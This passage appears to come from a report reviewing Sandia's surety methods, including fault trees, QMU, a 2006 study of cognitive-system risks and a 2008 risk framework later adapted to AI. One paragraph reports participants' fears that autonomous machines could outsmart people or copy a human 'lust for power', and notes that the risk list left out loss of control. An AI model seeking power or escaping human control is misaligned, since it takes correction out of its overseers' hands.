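| Position sensor | Reading freezes | Broken wire | Controller receives an old position | Hoist carries the load too far and may hit a worker | Reading stays the same while the motor runs | Second sensor of another type, with an automatic stop if the two disagree |

A full analysis has a row for every failure mode of every part. Some engineers also rate how likely and serious each failure is, in a version called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis. Sandia's reliability software included it, according to Randall.

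The method requires a list of failure modes. Engineers can write a fairly complete one for a steel hook, which may crack, bend or slip. Such a list is harder to write for software, which can follow its instructions and still cause an accident if the instructions are wrong. The table also covers failures one at a time, so it can miss a danger that arises only when two faults occur together.

### Fault trees and common causes

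Fault trees show how failures combine. Suppose the hoist has two safeguards to keep a load away from workers. A limit switch cuts the motor at the edge of the work area, and a light beam cuts it if somebody is in the way. Each fails once in every 1,000 "demands", or occasions when the hoist needs it.

The tree starts with the unwanted event and works down:

- **The load reaches a worker** if either of these happens:
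  - **One shared cause** disables both safeguards.
  - **Two separate failures** happen together:
    - The limit switch fails for a reason of its own.
    - The light beam fails for a reason of its own.

Engineers call the "either" branch an OR gate and the "together" branch an AND gate. They multiply the probabilities of independent events under an AND gate. For rare events under an OR gate, they can add the probabilities with very little error.

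If the safeguards never share a cause of failure, only the AND gate matters, and they fail together once in a million demands, as in the weapons calculation.

Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as the loss of a common power supply. This is a common-cause failure, and the calculation becomes:

Shared cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

Separate failures: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009

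Total: about 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000

The risk is about 50 times higher, although each safeguard is as reliable as before. The shared cause accounts for about 98% of the total risk.

Shared failures change which improvements are worth making. A third safeguard on the same power supply would hardly help, because a power failure would disable all three. If 5% of the two devices' failures were still shared, making both devices ten times more reliable would reduce the risk only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if their failures were fully independent. A separate power supply could help more than either change.

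To bring the risk down to two in a million, engineers would have to reduce the shared portion from 5% of failures to about 0.1%. Both safeguards would then fail from a shared cause about once in a million demands, which is too rare to measure in ordinary testing. Engineers must therefore rely on the design to keep the safeguards independent, as they do with a weapon's strong links, and they can also have different people maintain each safeguard.

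Fault trees require failure rates as well as a correct list of causes. Engineers can often get the rates for switches and motors from records of similar parts, but they had no comparable records for new software. Randall's team treated software as a "black box" that was certain to fail (a failure probability of one), and examined it more closely only if it belonged to a high-consequence part of the system. This assumption is cautious, but it reflects ignorance and doesn't measure how often the program fails. Lim, Fletcher and colleagues argued in 1994 that probabilistic methods were still the best approach to software safety, though they thought engineers needed more experience to learn the methods' limits.

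Separate analyses of one system can also rest on different assumptions. *The Use of Object-Oriented Analysis Methods in Surety Analysis*, a Sandia report, proposes that engineers build one shared model of the system and derive the risk analyses from it automatically. This would make the analyses consistent, but any mistake in the model would affect all of them.

### Margins and uncertainties

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. In 2001 its three weapons laboratories began using a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU, to help judge whether the weapons would still work. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, made QMU its principal method for assessing the stockpile.

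Imagine a component that fails at 100 degrees. Engineers estimate that it will reach 70 degrees in use, with an uncertainty of 20 degrees. The margin, M, is the distance from the best estimate to the threshold, and U is the uncertainty:

M = 100 − 70 = 30

M/U = 30/20 = 1.5

A ratio above 1 means the margin is larger than the stated uncertainty. Even if the estimate is 20 degrees too low, the component will reach 90 degrees, which is still 10 below its failure threshold. The uncertainty can include doubt about the threshold. The 20 degrees might consist of 12 for the component's temperature and 8 for the threshold, so in the worst case the component reaches 82 degrees and would fail at 92.

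How reassuring this is depends on what the engineers mean by an uncertainty of 20. If they have shown that the error cannot be larger, the component is safe. But they may mean one or two standard deviations, a common measure of how widely values spread around an average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the results are very different:

| Meaning of the uncertainty of 20 | Chance of crossing the threshold |
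|---|---|
| The largest possible error | Zero |
| Two standard deviations | About 0.1% |
| One standard deviation | About 7% |

The ratio is 1.5 in every row. It is not a probability of success, and it does not account for dangers that the engineers left out of the uncertainty.

QMU also requires a threshold that engineers know or can estimate within limits, such as the melting point of a metal. It is much harder to determine when a user trusts a machine too much.

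Congress asked for an independent review of QMU, which the National Research Council published as *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology for Assessing and Certifying* (2009). The council called QMU "a sound and valuable framework" and recommended wider use. It thought QMU helped the laboratories decide where to spend money and track how weapons aged, but it also found serious gaps.

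The laboratories had no agreed rule on whether "uncertainty" meant one standard deviation or two. They often treated their uncertainties as firm limits, although rare values might lie outside them. They had also concentrated on how the results of computer simulations changed with the inputs, and gave too little attention to errors in the simulations themselves. The National Research Council noted that the programs contained four adjustable "knobs", which scientists set to match past nuclear tests because they did not fully understand the physics. A simulation fitted this way may be wrong about an untested design. The Council also reported that, in the 2007 assessment, the laboratories explicitly applied QMU to only one performance measure for each type of warhead.

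The review also warned against mixing up two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose engineers say a device has a 90% chance of working. They may mean manufacturing varies and one device in ten is faulty. Using two devices then raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. But they may mean the devices are all practically identical and the engineers are 90% sure the design is right. Then either every device works or none does, and adding a second one doesn't improve the chance of success. Ignorance about a design thus has the same effect as a common cause in a fault tree.

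To distinguish these cases, the committee recommended showing how confident analysts are in each possible failure frequency, as Kaplan and Garrick had proposed in 1981. Garrick was a member of the committee and wrote the appendix on this subject. The recommendation is still good because a single ratio cannot separate the two cases.

Sandia's own specialists had already accepted much of this criticism. In *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2006), Pilch, Trucano and Helton argued that QMU was a way of gathering and presenting evidence, and that a set of ratios would hide how analysts had arrived at the uncertainty. They wanted engineers to report random variation separately from lack of knowledge. They also added a fourth question to the three in the risk triple: how much confidence do we have in the answers to the other three?

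Pilch and colleagues' main answer to critics was that decisions should be "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", with officials considering QMU results together with cost, politics and expert judgement. They also insisted that measuring uncertainty did not replace good design, safety factors or backup systems. They thought QMU would still improve on Sandia's older practice, in which engineers made cautious assumptions, asserted that the margin was adequate and relied on colleagues to challenge them. QMU requires engineers to state how large they think the margin is and how wrong they might be.

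This is a reasonable defence, but it makes QMU less decisive. Two groups of officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same ratio of 1.5 because they trusted different experts. Pilch and colleagues accepted that judgement would always play a part, and asked decision-makers to document the information they used so that others could follow and reproduce the decision.

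## The 2006 study of risks from cognitive systems

By 2006, engineers had for decades applied surety methods to weapons, reactors and other machines whose dangers they knew fairly well. Cognitive systems were harder because many existed only as prototypes or ideas, and there was no agreed list of what could go wrong. Peercy and colleagues spent about two months asking people what worried them about the technology, then asked Sandia's surety specialists which of their methods might help.

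Peercy was a mathematician who worked on the quality of weapons and software, and Shaneyfelt was a software researcher in Sandia's cognitive systems group. Their co-authors at the University of New Mexico were a lawyer who taught bioethics, a computer engineer who simulated neural systems, and an electrical engineer who studied the social effects of new technologies.

### Workshops, questionnaires and discussions

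The team collected its first concerns at three workshops in the summer of 2006. In Santa Fe, two team members put up a poster of imaginary cases, with white space for visitors' comments. Shaneyfelt led a six-person ethics group at West Point. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the third workshop, where participants wondered whether people would one day have brain-based lie detectors at home. They also asked when the question "Is it ethical to use it?" would become "Is it ethical not to use it?"

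Santa Fe workshop participants who filled in a questionnaire served as a baseline group. The team then recruited four more groups: professors with no technical background in cognitive science, members of the public with at least a bachelor's degree, researchers in the field, and Sandia's surety specialists. Each of these four groups met for 90 minutes, including about an hour of discussion, which the team recorded and transcribed without names.

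The questionnaire had ten questions, most of them answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The five groups returned 41 responses, and the respondents were mostly middle-aged and mostly male. Peercy and colleagues wanted to see whether different kinds of people had different worries, and did not claim that their sample was statistically valid.

All five groups thought that cognitive technology would probably cause societal and ethical problems. Of nine areas of application, respondents were most concerned about medicine, privacy, human enhancement, law and policy, and the military. Most respondents held scientists responsible for the results of their research, including unintended ones. They strongly agreed that scientists should explain and discuss their work with the public, but agreed less on whether public opinion should influence the direction of research. Opinions were evenly spread on how easily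 a scientist would notice the ethical problems in her own project.

These results are only a rough guide to opinion. Even if the team had chosen the 41 people at random, a result of 50% would have had a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem. Almost any powerful technology is likely to raise ethical issues in medicine or the military, and the team did not ask about a familiar technology for comparison. It also did not ask people to rate the eleven risks it eventually listed, so the scores cannot rank them.

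In a 2007 press release about the study by Peercy and colleagues, Shaneyfelt said that all participants saw some threat, particularly in privacy, legal matters, ownership and reliability. She also said that scientists and the public had similar concerns, and called this agreement unusual. It is less surprising given that everyone in the public group had a degree, and the other participants worked at Sandia or the university or had attended a specialist workshop. The questionnaire had no question about ownership or reliability, so any evidence of agreement on those two must come from the discussions.

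### From 14 concerns to 11 risks

The team first condensed its material into 14 "perceived" risks: hype and backlash, dependency, equity, fallibility, human enhancement, identity, inevitability, legal liability, loss of diversity, moral and religious objections, ownership, privacy, scepticism, and trade-offs. The surety group discussed this list, and the team revised it using all the discussions and questionnaires.

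Seven headings changed little or not at all. Fallibility became reliability, and the legal questions shifted from liability to ownership. Identity, inevitability, scepticism and trade-offs were no longer headings, and national security was a new one.

No reason is given for these changes, but most of the missing concerns appear under other headings. Identity moved to moral and religious risks. Trade-offs, the fear that improving one kind of thinking would weaken another, moved to diversity. Inevitability, the feeling that the technology was coming regardless of what people wanted, became part of national security. Doubts that anyone could build an accurate model of human thought fit best under reliability, and the question of whose values an "ethical" machine should follow reappears under moral risks.

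The final list omits some concerns raised earlier. People in Santa Fe had worried about infection and about devices degrading inside the brain. The preliminary list still included "long-term side effects" under human enhancement, but the final version mentions only changes to human evolution there. None of the eleven headings covers health or losing control of a machine, although one respondent warned that truly autonomous machines would soon outsmart us. Another participant feared that a system that copied the human brain closely enough might also copy its lust for power.

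The table below lists the final risks. In it, "safety principles" are the four principles from weapons work. "Reliability methods" are failure modes and effects analysis, fault trees, probabilistic methods, human factors and sensitivity analysis (changing an input to see how much the result changes). The "quality methodology" was a procedure Sandia was developing to check weapon designs against their requirements.

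| Risk | Main concern | Methods the authors suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (high priority) | Everything breaks eventually, and neuroscience lacks a broad theory | Safety principles, reliability methods, QMU, quality methodology, monitoring for early signs of harm |
| Privacy (high priority) | Theft or misuse of a model of a person | Encryption, less personal detail in the model, QMU |
| Liability | Who is responsible for a malfunction, and what counts as informed consent | Due diligence, encryption, QMU, quality methodology, safety principles, reliability methods |
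| Legal, ownership and intellectual property | Who owns, controls and profits from a system | Encryption, QMU, quality methodology, safety principles, reliability methods |
| National security | Cheap technology that is attractive to enemies | Security during development and in the design, safety principles, reliability methods, encryption, QMU, quality methodology, international governance |
| Hype and backlash | Inflated claims and exaggerated fears | Evidence of safety and reliability, public discussion |
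| Dependency | Reliance on machines and loss of human abilities | Redundancy, backups, high reliability |
| Diversity | One way of thinking crowds out others | QMU, quality methodology |
| Equity | A wider gap between rich and poor | Mainly public policy, with help to make systems work where infrastructure is poor |
| Human enhancement | Irreversible changes to human evolution | Open discussion, safety principles, reliability methods, QMU, quality methodology |
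| Moral, religious and spiritual | Conflict with faith, and questions about identity and human nature | Clear limits on systems, individual choice, possible tests using an "ethical system" |

### Reliability, privacy and equity

Reliability is the closest of these risks to ordinary surety work. Engineers can list the ways an implant's battery might fail and trace the effects of each.

The study also adapted the weapon safety principles to software. Isolation meant keeping critical parts of a program separate so that they could not interact in undefined ways. Incompatibility meant designing interfaces that made unintended connections impossible. For inoperability, the study suggested fail-safe designs and thorough exception handling, which is code that takes over when an operation goes wrong.

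Exception handling gives less protection than a weapon's weak link, which fails safely even in a fire that nobody foresaw. It works only if the program can detect that something is wrong, and a cognitive model that produces bad advice with high confidence may not trigger it.

For privacy, the 2006 study specifically suggests encrypting the cognitive model and limiting the personal detail in it. Encryption is a good defence against a thief, but it does much less to stop an employer from using a model of a worker against her interests, because the employer may have the key.

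In earlier work on electronic medical records, one participant had seen that people were comfortable with doctors reading their records but alarmed by the idea of an insurance company, an employer or the government reading them. Keeping less detail in the model would help against both thieves and employers, but it would also make the model less like the person, and that likeness is often the reason for building it.

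The 2006 study relied mainly on public policy to address equity. Participants imagined students with artificially raised exam scores and job applicants who had to compete with people with enhanced brains. Surety methods can do little about such inequities, and better engineering could make them worse. A dependable memory implant that only the rich could afford would widen the gap more than one that often failed.

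The suggested remedies for dependency have a similar problem. Backups make it less likely that people will lose a system they rely on. But participants also feared that people would lose skills they no longer practised, and people need to practise less when a system is more dependable. A backup could therefore make the remaining failures more harmful.

### Where the authors drew the limit

Peercy and colleagues did not think surety could solve every problem on their list. To explain where it applied, they used Althaus's (2005) survey of how different disciplines understand risk, *A Disciplinary Perspective on the Epistemological Status of Risk*. Althaus argued that each discipline uses its own kind of knowledge to make sense of the unknown. Peercy and colleagues took twelve "dimensions" of risk from her survey, including legal, artistic and theological ones.

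The researchers concluded that surety methods mainly suited three dimensions: the mathematical and logical, the scientific and measurable, and the economic and decisional. In the other dimensions, the methods might support an argument but would probably be less effective at reducing risk directly. The researchers still expected safe and reliable technology to make public debate about sharing its benefits much easier.

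Surety can help courts decide who is liable for harm. The 2006 study noted that tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, assigns responsibility according to each party's ability to reduce the risk. A fault tree could show a court which part failed and who could have prevented it, but the court would still have to decide whether the developer, the company or the user should pay.

The 2006 study was more optimistic about hype and backlash. It expressed the hope that surety methods could help to create "a fact-based debate rather than a values-based debate". Good evidence can correct inflated claims and exaggerated fears, but it may not change the mind of somebody who objects to brain enhancement on religious grounds, because that objection doesn't rest on a mistake about failure rates.

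### How useful the matching is

The 2006 study assigned QMU to seven of the eleven risks, the quality methodology to six, safety principles and reliability methods to five each, and encryption to four. Liability, ownership and national security all received the same five methods, so the assignments give a designer little guidance on how to deal with ownership in particular.

Some of the matches are also hard to understand. For example, using QMU for diversity would require a threshold for how alike people's thinking can become before the similarity does harm. Peercy and colleagues did not suggest a threshold or explain how to measure the distance to it.

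The 2006 study defined risk using the risk triple but did not estimate the likelihood or the losses for any of its eleven entries. Estimating them would have been difficult, because a heading such as "liability" covers too many different events to have a single probability, and an analyst needs a specific scenario to estimate one.

One participant gave a good example, in which a household system wrongly detects a break-in and locks all the doors during a fire, so the children cannot get out. Suppose, with invented figures, that false alarms keep the doors locked for a total of 100 minutes a year, and that the house has a one in 300 chance of a fire each year. If false alarms and fires are unrelated, the chance of a fire starting while the doors are wrongly locked is about one in 1.6 million a year.

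However, the fire itself might cause the false alarm, for example if the heat shatters a window. If this happened in one fire out of ten, the annual chance would be one in 3,000, which is more than 500 times higher. A fault tree would help the designer notice this common cause. She could then install locks that always open from the inside, which would remove much of the danger whichever figure was right. Surety methods can be very useful for a problem like this, but the study did not analyze any scenario in this much detail.

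The study's priorities are also unclear. The authors gave the highest priority to privacy, reliability, and the legal and ownership questions in the text, but marked only privacy and reliability as high priority in the table. They did not explain the difference. Peercy and colleagues kept the same two marks when they reprinted the table in 2008.

The surety group produced the ranking, and its members agreed that all three risks were very important to individuals and to society. Their opinion is valuable, but as specialists in safety, reliability and security, they might naturally give more weight to problems in those fields. The study also describes privacy and reliability as particularly suitable for surety analysis. A group of employment lawyers or poverty researchers might have ranked the risks differently.

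Priorities also changed with the application. Participants worried a lot about privacy when a system modelled an individual, but less when it modelled the general behaviour of a group. One participant objected to discussing highly invasive devices together with familiar ones such as cochlear implants, comparing this to grouping mass murder with jaywalking because both are crimes. Ranking the risks of each application separately would probably be more useful.

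### The participants' objections

The participant who asked for a threat model wanted the team to start by defining a system's benefit, the assets that needed protection, the likely threats and the vulnerabilities. Without these, it is hard to know how much a risk matters. For example, stealing a model that contains nothing important might do little harm. The study does not give a threat model for any of the eleven entries.

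The study also reported considerable confusion in all the discussions about what cognitive systems were and how people might use them. One person may have been imagining a brain implant and another software that gives advice, so the same answer on the questionnaire could refer to very different technologies. A participant suggested that researchers should either define "cognitive" as well as physicists define physics or stop using the word.

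Another objection was about validation, which means checking that a system is good enough for its intended use. If a system should give better judgements than its user, one participant asked, "how do you validate that?"

A model that imitates an expert is easier to test, because we can compare its answers with the expert's. If the model is meant to outperform the expert, a disagreement could be either a mistake or an improvement. Sometimes we can find out which by waiting for the result, as with a weather forecast. But this requires many similar cases, and another participant asked whether we could trust machines with decisions that nobody had faced before. The study mentions that Sandia was developing a way to measure how accurately computer models make predictions, but it does not explain how this would work in such cases.

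One participant, applying weapon safety principles to brain implants, thought it was a bad idea to connect a powered device to a working brain. The device might create a "sneak path", an unplanned route for energy, and could damage the brain even if it worked as intended. The participant also thought engineers would find it almost impossible to screen for unintended functions in any device powerful enough to be interesting.

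If a device only monitors a person's mental state, designers could use a form of energy that cannot act directly on the brain. But a device that improves memory has to send energy and information into the brain, so complete isolation would make it useless. A nuclear weapon can keep its barrier closed until someone deliberately uses it, whereas an implant needs an open path whenever it is working. Participants suggested limiting how much power could reach certain regions. This might prevent physical damage, but a current too weak to do damage could still carry misleading information.

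### What a pilot study could achieve

Precise probabilities would be too much to expect from a two-month pilot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes failure rates based on long experience with a component from experts' estimates for a new type of component. There was little experience with cognitive systems in 2006, so the team would have had to rely mostly on estimates. It could still have asked the surety specialists for rough probability ranges for two or three specific scenarios, which would have shown how much they disagreed.

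Small discussion groups are better at finding concerns than at measuring them. A team of reliability engineers working alone might not have heard how people react to sharing their medical records, or one participant's suggestion that a community, and not just the individual, should decide whether to allow a cognitive model of that person.

Peercy and colleagues described the groups as a pilot and planned to recruit people of more varied ages, genders and occupations in future. They recommended publishing the results in a journal and doing a follow-on study to develop a framework that would define cognitive systems clearly and connect their risks with surety methods.

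## The surety engineering framework of 2008 and its later version for AI

The 2006 team had recommended a follow-on study, and Sandia paid for one in 2008 from its internal research fund. In that study, Peercy and colleagues designed a procedure for project teams to follow from the first idea for a system until its retirement. They called it a surety engineering framework. They wrote it with cognitive systems in mind but thought it would work for any system.

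### Five models and six steps

The framework consists of five "models", each covering one part of the work.

The **specification model** holds the requirements. Behavioural requirements include what the system does, how fast it responds and how it protects privacy. Others concern its physical structure, which for a brain implant includes heat and electrical energy. Environmental requirements cover normal, abnormal and hostile conditions before, during and after each use. For example, a system for questioning a suspect would need requirements for the suspect's condition afterwards.

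The **design model** describes how the system will meet these requirements. Peercy and colleagues used Sandia's own architecture, in which perceptual systems take in information, cognitive functions handle memory and emotion, and an infrastructure connects the two. Another team could use a different architecture and keep the rest of the framework.

In the **evaluation model**, engineers test the design against the requirements and record any shortfall as a gap. The **risk model** covers what could turn a gap into harm. The **maturity model** rates whether the system is developed well enough for its intended use. The team may then change the design or the requirements and test again to see whether the gaps have shrunk.

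The models draw on "normative references", meaning standards, lessons from earlier projects and expert opinion. Peercy and colleagues acknowledged that neuroscience had few of these. This weakens the framework where teams most need it, because without an accepted standard they must base their acceptance criteria on their own judgement.

A team applies the framework in six steps:

1. **Classify the application.** Describe its intended and unintended uses, and decide how mature it needs to be.
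2. **Derive the models.** Write the requirements and acceptance criteria, develop the design and choose the tests.
3. **Look for areas of risk,** including ethical, legal and societal ones.
4. **Do the research or development work,** testing for gaps along the way.
5. **Report the results** to reviewers inside and outside the organisation, and keep monitoring any product in use.
6. **Feed the lessons back** into the framework's models and references.

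The team repeats the steps as the system moves from concept to production. The sixth step should improve the framework over time, but only if many projects use it.

### Following one requirement

Each requirement has nine data items. The first five define it, and the other four link it to tests, results and risks. One case study concerned a planned system for recognising people by their irises at a distance. It gave the basic requirement and a general plan for testing, but no identifier or numerical threshold, and it listed the results as to be determined. The table fills in the missing details with invented entries.

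| Data item | Entry for the iris system |
|---|---|
| 1. Identifier | IRIS-1 (invented) |
| 2. Dependencies | Sharp images and enough light at 3 metres or more; software from Carnegie Mellon University |
| 3. Statement | Recognise cooperative people from 3 to 5 metres away |
| 4. Rationale | People at a checkpoint should not have to put an eye close to a camera (invented) |
| 5. Acceptance criterion | Recognise the right person in at least 95% of attempts at 5 metres, with at most one false match in 1,000 comparisons (invented) |
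| 6. Verification approach | Trials with human subjects, judged against results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| 7. Evidence | 368 successes in 400 attempts, or 92%, with few enough false matches (invented) |
| 8. Gap indicator | 3 percentage points, give or take about 2.7 (invented) |
| 9. Risk inference | Low for passport checks, high for a watch list (invented) |

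The acceptance criterion needs two numbers because the system can make two kinds of error. If it accepts looser matches, it will correctly recognise more people but also misidentify more. NIST's results show this trade-off as a curve. The results come from cooperative people at close range in nearly ideal conditions, so Peercy and colleagues treated them as an upper bound on what the new system could achieve. The case study's requirement specified only a distance, so a system that recognised one person in ten at 4 metres could arguably have met it.

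The framework also calls for stating the uncertainty in each gap. With 400 independent attempts, the true shortfall could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 6 points. If only 20 volunteers made all 400 attempts, the uncertainty would probably be larger, because someone with drooping eyelids might fail every time.

The ninth item depends on the judgement of a person whom Peercy and colleagues call a "risk agent". Suppose 10,000 travellers a day use the system for passport checks. At 95% accuracy, 500 of them would need to see an officer, and at 92%, 800 would. The extra 300 would be a nuisance and add to staffing costs. But if the system is used to find people on a watch list, the same drop in accuracy means missing three more out of every 100 wanted people who pass the camera. The requirement and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from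 how the system is used.

### How a gap becomes a priority

The arithmetic engineers can do with a gap depends on how they measured it. A gap in percentage points has a true zero, so 6 points is twice as much as 3. Ratings such as "low", "medium" and "high" only put things in order, and numbering them 1, 2 and 3 doesn't make the steps between them equal. Labels such as "privacy" and "reliability" have no order. Peercy and colleagues therefore warned against doing ordinary arithmetic on ratings and labels, which rules out the common shortcut of multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score.

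Each gap has an owner, who makes a first judgement of how serious and urgent it is. The owner can accept the gap, investigate its root cause, start work on reducing it or refer it to someone more senior.

The risk model then pairs the gap with a threat. In the case studies, Peercy and colleagues wrote that a vulnerability plus a threat equals a potential consequence. The threat can be an attacker or normal use, which can also expose a defect. Analysts rate the likelihood and impact for a specific scenario and check whether a similar gap has appeared before.

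The team can respond in five ways: work to reduce the risk, move a requirement to another part of the design, keep watching the risk, accept it, or change the requirement. The team can lower a requirement as long as the system still meets its users' needs. In the iris example, lowering the criterion from 95% to 90% would close the gap without improving the camera. This may be reasonable if 95% was arbitrary, but it also gives a team under pressure an easy way to close a gap.

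Finally, decision-makers receive a list of risks in order of priority, with options for reducing them. They can add considerations such as culture and accountability, and consult outside experts or the public. The ordering is the weak point, because Peercy and colleagues gave no rule for combining likelihood with impact, or for deciding whether a likely breach of privacy matters more than an unlikely injury. They did suggest that a project could define its tables of likelihood and consequence early, which would make it harder for people to adjust the categories after seeing the results.

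### The maturity matrix

The maturity model is a grid with six attributes and four levels. Two concern how faithfully the system represents human psychology and human physiology. The other four are the environments it covers, its surety engineering, its treatment of ethical, legal and societal issues, and its risk mitigation. The table shows the requirements for environments and for ethical issues arising from unintended use.

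| Level | Typical system | Environments covered | Ethical issues from unintended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early research | Some normal use | Effects on the public unknown |
| 1 | Prototype in experimental use | Normal, some abnormal | Partly identified, not yet addressed |
| 2 | Product in controlled use | Normal and abnormal, some hostile | Identified and partly addressed through technical review |
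| 3 | Certified product for high-consequence decisions | Normal, abnormal and hostile | Addressed through technical, management and public review |

A team compares the system's current level with the level its intended use requires. An iris scanner at Level 0 might be acceptable in a laboratory with volunteers, but not at an airport.

The levels combine the harm a failure could do with the quality of the work done to prevent it. Level 0 means both low consequences and weak evidence. A badly tested product on general sale has weak evidence but high consequences, so it doesn't fit any level. The grid works better if a team uses the consequences to decide which level it needs and the evidence to decide which level it has reached.

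The framework also leaves full study of hostile conditions to the higher levels. Peercy and colleagues wrote that the failure of a Level 2 product could injure or kill people, yet their matrix requires only limited study of hostile use at that level. Sandia's weapon designers had considered theft and sabotage before a weapon entered service.

### What the case studies found

In a project funded in 2005, Sandia had already built the first system, a computer workstation meant to detect its user's mental state. An eye tracker followed the user's attention, a chair sensed posture, a mouse measured pressure and a thermal camera recorded the face. The software compared what the user was reading with a model based on text gathered earlier. It could then point out instant messages relevant to the user's task.

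The project's lead researcher evaluated the workstation by using it and observing how it performed. All the sensors worked with the computer, but no one had extensively tested whether each measurement was valid. The project reached no definite conclusions about a user's mental state.

The iris system was still an idea when Peercy and colleagues assessed it. Its first version would recognise cooperative people from 3 to 5 metres away. A second would recognise uncooperative people too, from at least 10 metres. Proposed uses included airport screening and identifying intruders.

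The ratings for the two projects were as follows:

| Risk | Workstation: likelihood, impact | Iris system: likelihood, impact | Marked as a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment injures someone | Low, high | Low, high | No |
| Personal data gets out | Low, medium | High, high | No |
| Someone draws unfair conclusions about a user's mental state | Low, medium | Not listed | No |
| Components do not work together | Medium, medium | Medium, high | Yes |
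| The main measurement fails | High, medium | High, high (two entries, for image quality and lighting) | Yes |
| Sandia cuts the funding | Low, medium | Low, medium | Yes |

Peercy and colleagues marked nine gaps, counting a funding cut twice for each project because they listed two consequences of it. All nine were threats to the projects themselves. They marked no gap for any of the possible harms to people.

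The privacy rating for the iris system is the hardest to understand. Peercy and colleagues rated both the likelihood and the impact of a data breach as high, but marked no gap because a board that oversees research on human subjects would review the project. They did not say whether the likelihood rating took that review into account. If it did, they should surely have marked a gap.

The meaning of "gap" also changed. In the framework, a gap is the difference between a criterion and the evidence, with a statement of uncertainty. In the risk tables, a gap is marked yes or no, and the answer seems to depend mostly on whether the project already has a relevant practice. The tables don't rank the gaps, so the case studies never show how to get from a gap to a priority.

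Some entries conflict with the rest of the report. The workstation's sensors had all worked together, but the risk table still listed a medium likelihood that they would not. Peercy and colleagues identified no hostile uses or possible misuse of the iris system, yet its designers were planning for people who would look away or wear hats to avoid recognition. A government could also use such a system to track people without their consent.

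The workstation study did better on misuse. Peercy and colleagues noted that a supervisor could use the readings to deny someone a promotion or even demote them, but they mentioned this only in the maturity matrix. The closest entry in the risk table covers unfair conclusions, and its safeguard was to communicate the project's aims clearly. This may be enough for researchers testing their own equipment, but it would not protect an office worker whose manager had different aims. Peercy and colleagues warned that safeguards suitable for the laboratory would probably be inadequate later.

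Both projects appear to have reached Level 1 for physiological representation, because they used or planned to use calibrated equipment, and Level 0 for the other five attributes. These low scores are reasonable for early research, but they mean we can learn little from the case studies about how the framework would work for a finished product.

### The memory model and lie detection

The third case was a computer model of human memory and reasoning that simulated the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories of personal experiences. The researchers planned to give memory tasks to people with and without normal hippocampal function, then give the same tasks to the model with and without its simulated hippocampus. This is a demanding test because the model has to reproduce how people's memory fails as well as how it works.

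Peercy and colleagues rewrote the project's plans as a list of requirements and added comments. The researchers had planned to validate a model adapted from the literature "if needed", and Peercy and colleagues replied that validation would almost certainly be necessary. They also wanted independent reviewers, because the researchers planned to have one part of the team check another part's work. The researchers intended to document the software with well-organised comments in the code, but Peercy and colleagues thought these were no substitute for a proper design document.

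These comments are specific and useful, and may be the report's best evidence that the framework can improve a project. However, Peercy specialised in software quality and might have made the same comments without the framework. He and his colleagues also said that they had not analysed the potential gaps in detail, and that the project still needed to do more on surety and ethical concerns.

The same appendix considered devices for detecting lies, including the polygraph, brain scans, voice analysis and thermal cameras. It drew on a 2006 report for the US intelligence community, which concluded that none of these devices had scientific proof of accuracy and reliability. One suggestion was to use several together, which Peercy and colleagues compared to the layers of protection in a weapon.

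The benefit depends on how the devices are combined. Suppose each device catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of truthful people. These figures are invented and probably generous. If the devices make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Rule for calling someone a liar | Liars caught | Truthful people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One device flags them | 80% | 10% |
| Both of two devices flag them | 64% | 1% |
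| Either of two devices flags them | 96% | 19% |
| At least two of three devices flag them | 90% | 3% |

With two devices, these rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other, while a majority vote among three devices reduces both. But the devices mostly detect signs of stress, and a frightened person who is telling the truth could set off all three. Fear would then be a common cause of failure, so the extra devices would add much less protection than the table suggests.

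### How strong the evidence is

The case studies show that engineers can apply the framework's tables to real research projects, but there is no evidence that doing so made any of the systems safer. Peercy and colleagues assessed the workstation and the iris system using project documents and interviews with the lead researchers. They did not compare the results with an ordinary project review or check later whether the risks they listed had materialised. The workstation project was already complete, so the assessment could not have influenced its design.

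Peercy and colleagues called the framework "still fairly immature" and recommended trying it on a variety of projects at different stages. They also quoted a potential customer who called it "an elegant model" after seeing a presentation, but who had not used it. A better test would give the same early design to two similar teams, one with the framework and one with its usual checklist, and see which team predicted more of the problems that later occurred.

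### Engineering ethical requirements

Peercy and colleagues proposed treating ethical, legal and societal concerns the same way as technical ones. A team would describe how people might use or misuse the system, write requirements, test the design and record the gaps.

This works well for some concerns. For example, Peercy and colleagues asked whether a computer model of a person should have an expiry date. A company could promise to delete its model of an employee within 30 days of the employee's departure, and an auditor could check by searching its servers and backups. If a copy is still there after 45 days, the company has missed its requirement by 15 days.

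It is much harder to test whether the company should have made the model at all. Peercy and colleagues suggested a "public acceptance index" as one possible measure, but most people surveyed might approve of modelling employees even if the practice is unfair to the employees. Even choosing the criteria is an ethical decision, and Peercy and colleagues worried that a small group with similar backgrounds would build its own biases into the criteria. They left how to apply QMU and formal testing to ethics for future research.

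### The version for AI

Sandia researchers later adapted the framework to AI. In *A Surety Engineering Framework and Process*, which the Department of Energy's online catalogue dates to September 2019, Shaneyfelt and colleagues kept the basic plan of modelling a system's specification, design, evaluation and risk indicators, and basing decisions on the results. They argued that ethical, legal and social issues can affect a technology's success as much as safety, reliability and security do.

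They also claimed that "engineering" these issues can provide the scientific rigour needed to reduce the risks of AI significantly. The earlier case studies support this claim only weakly, because ethical issues were among the least developed parts of both the workstation and iris assessments, and neither assessment measured a reduction in risk.

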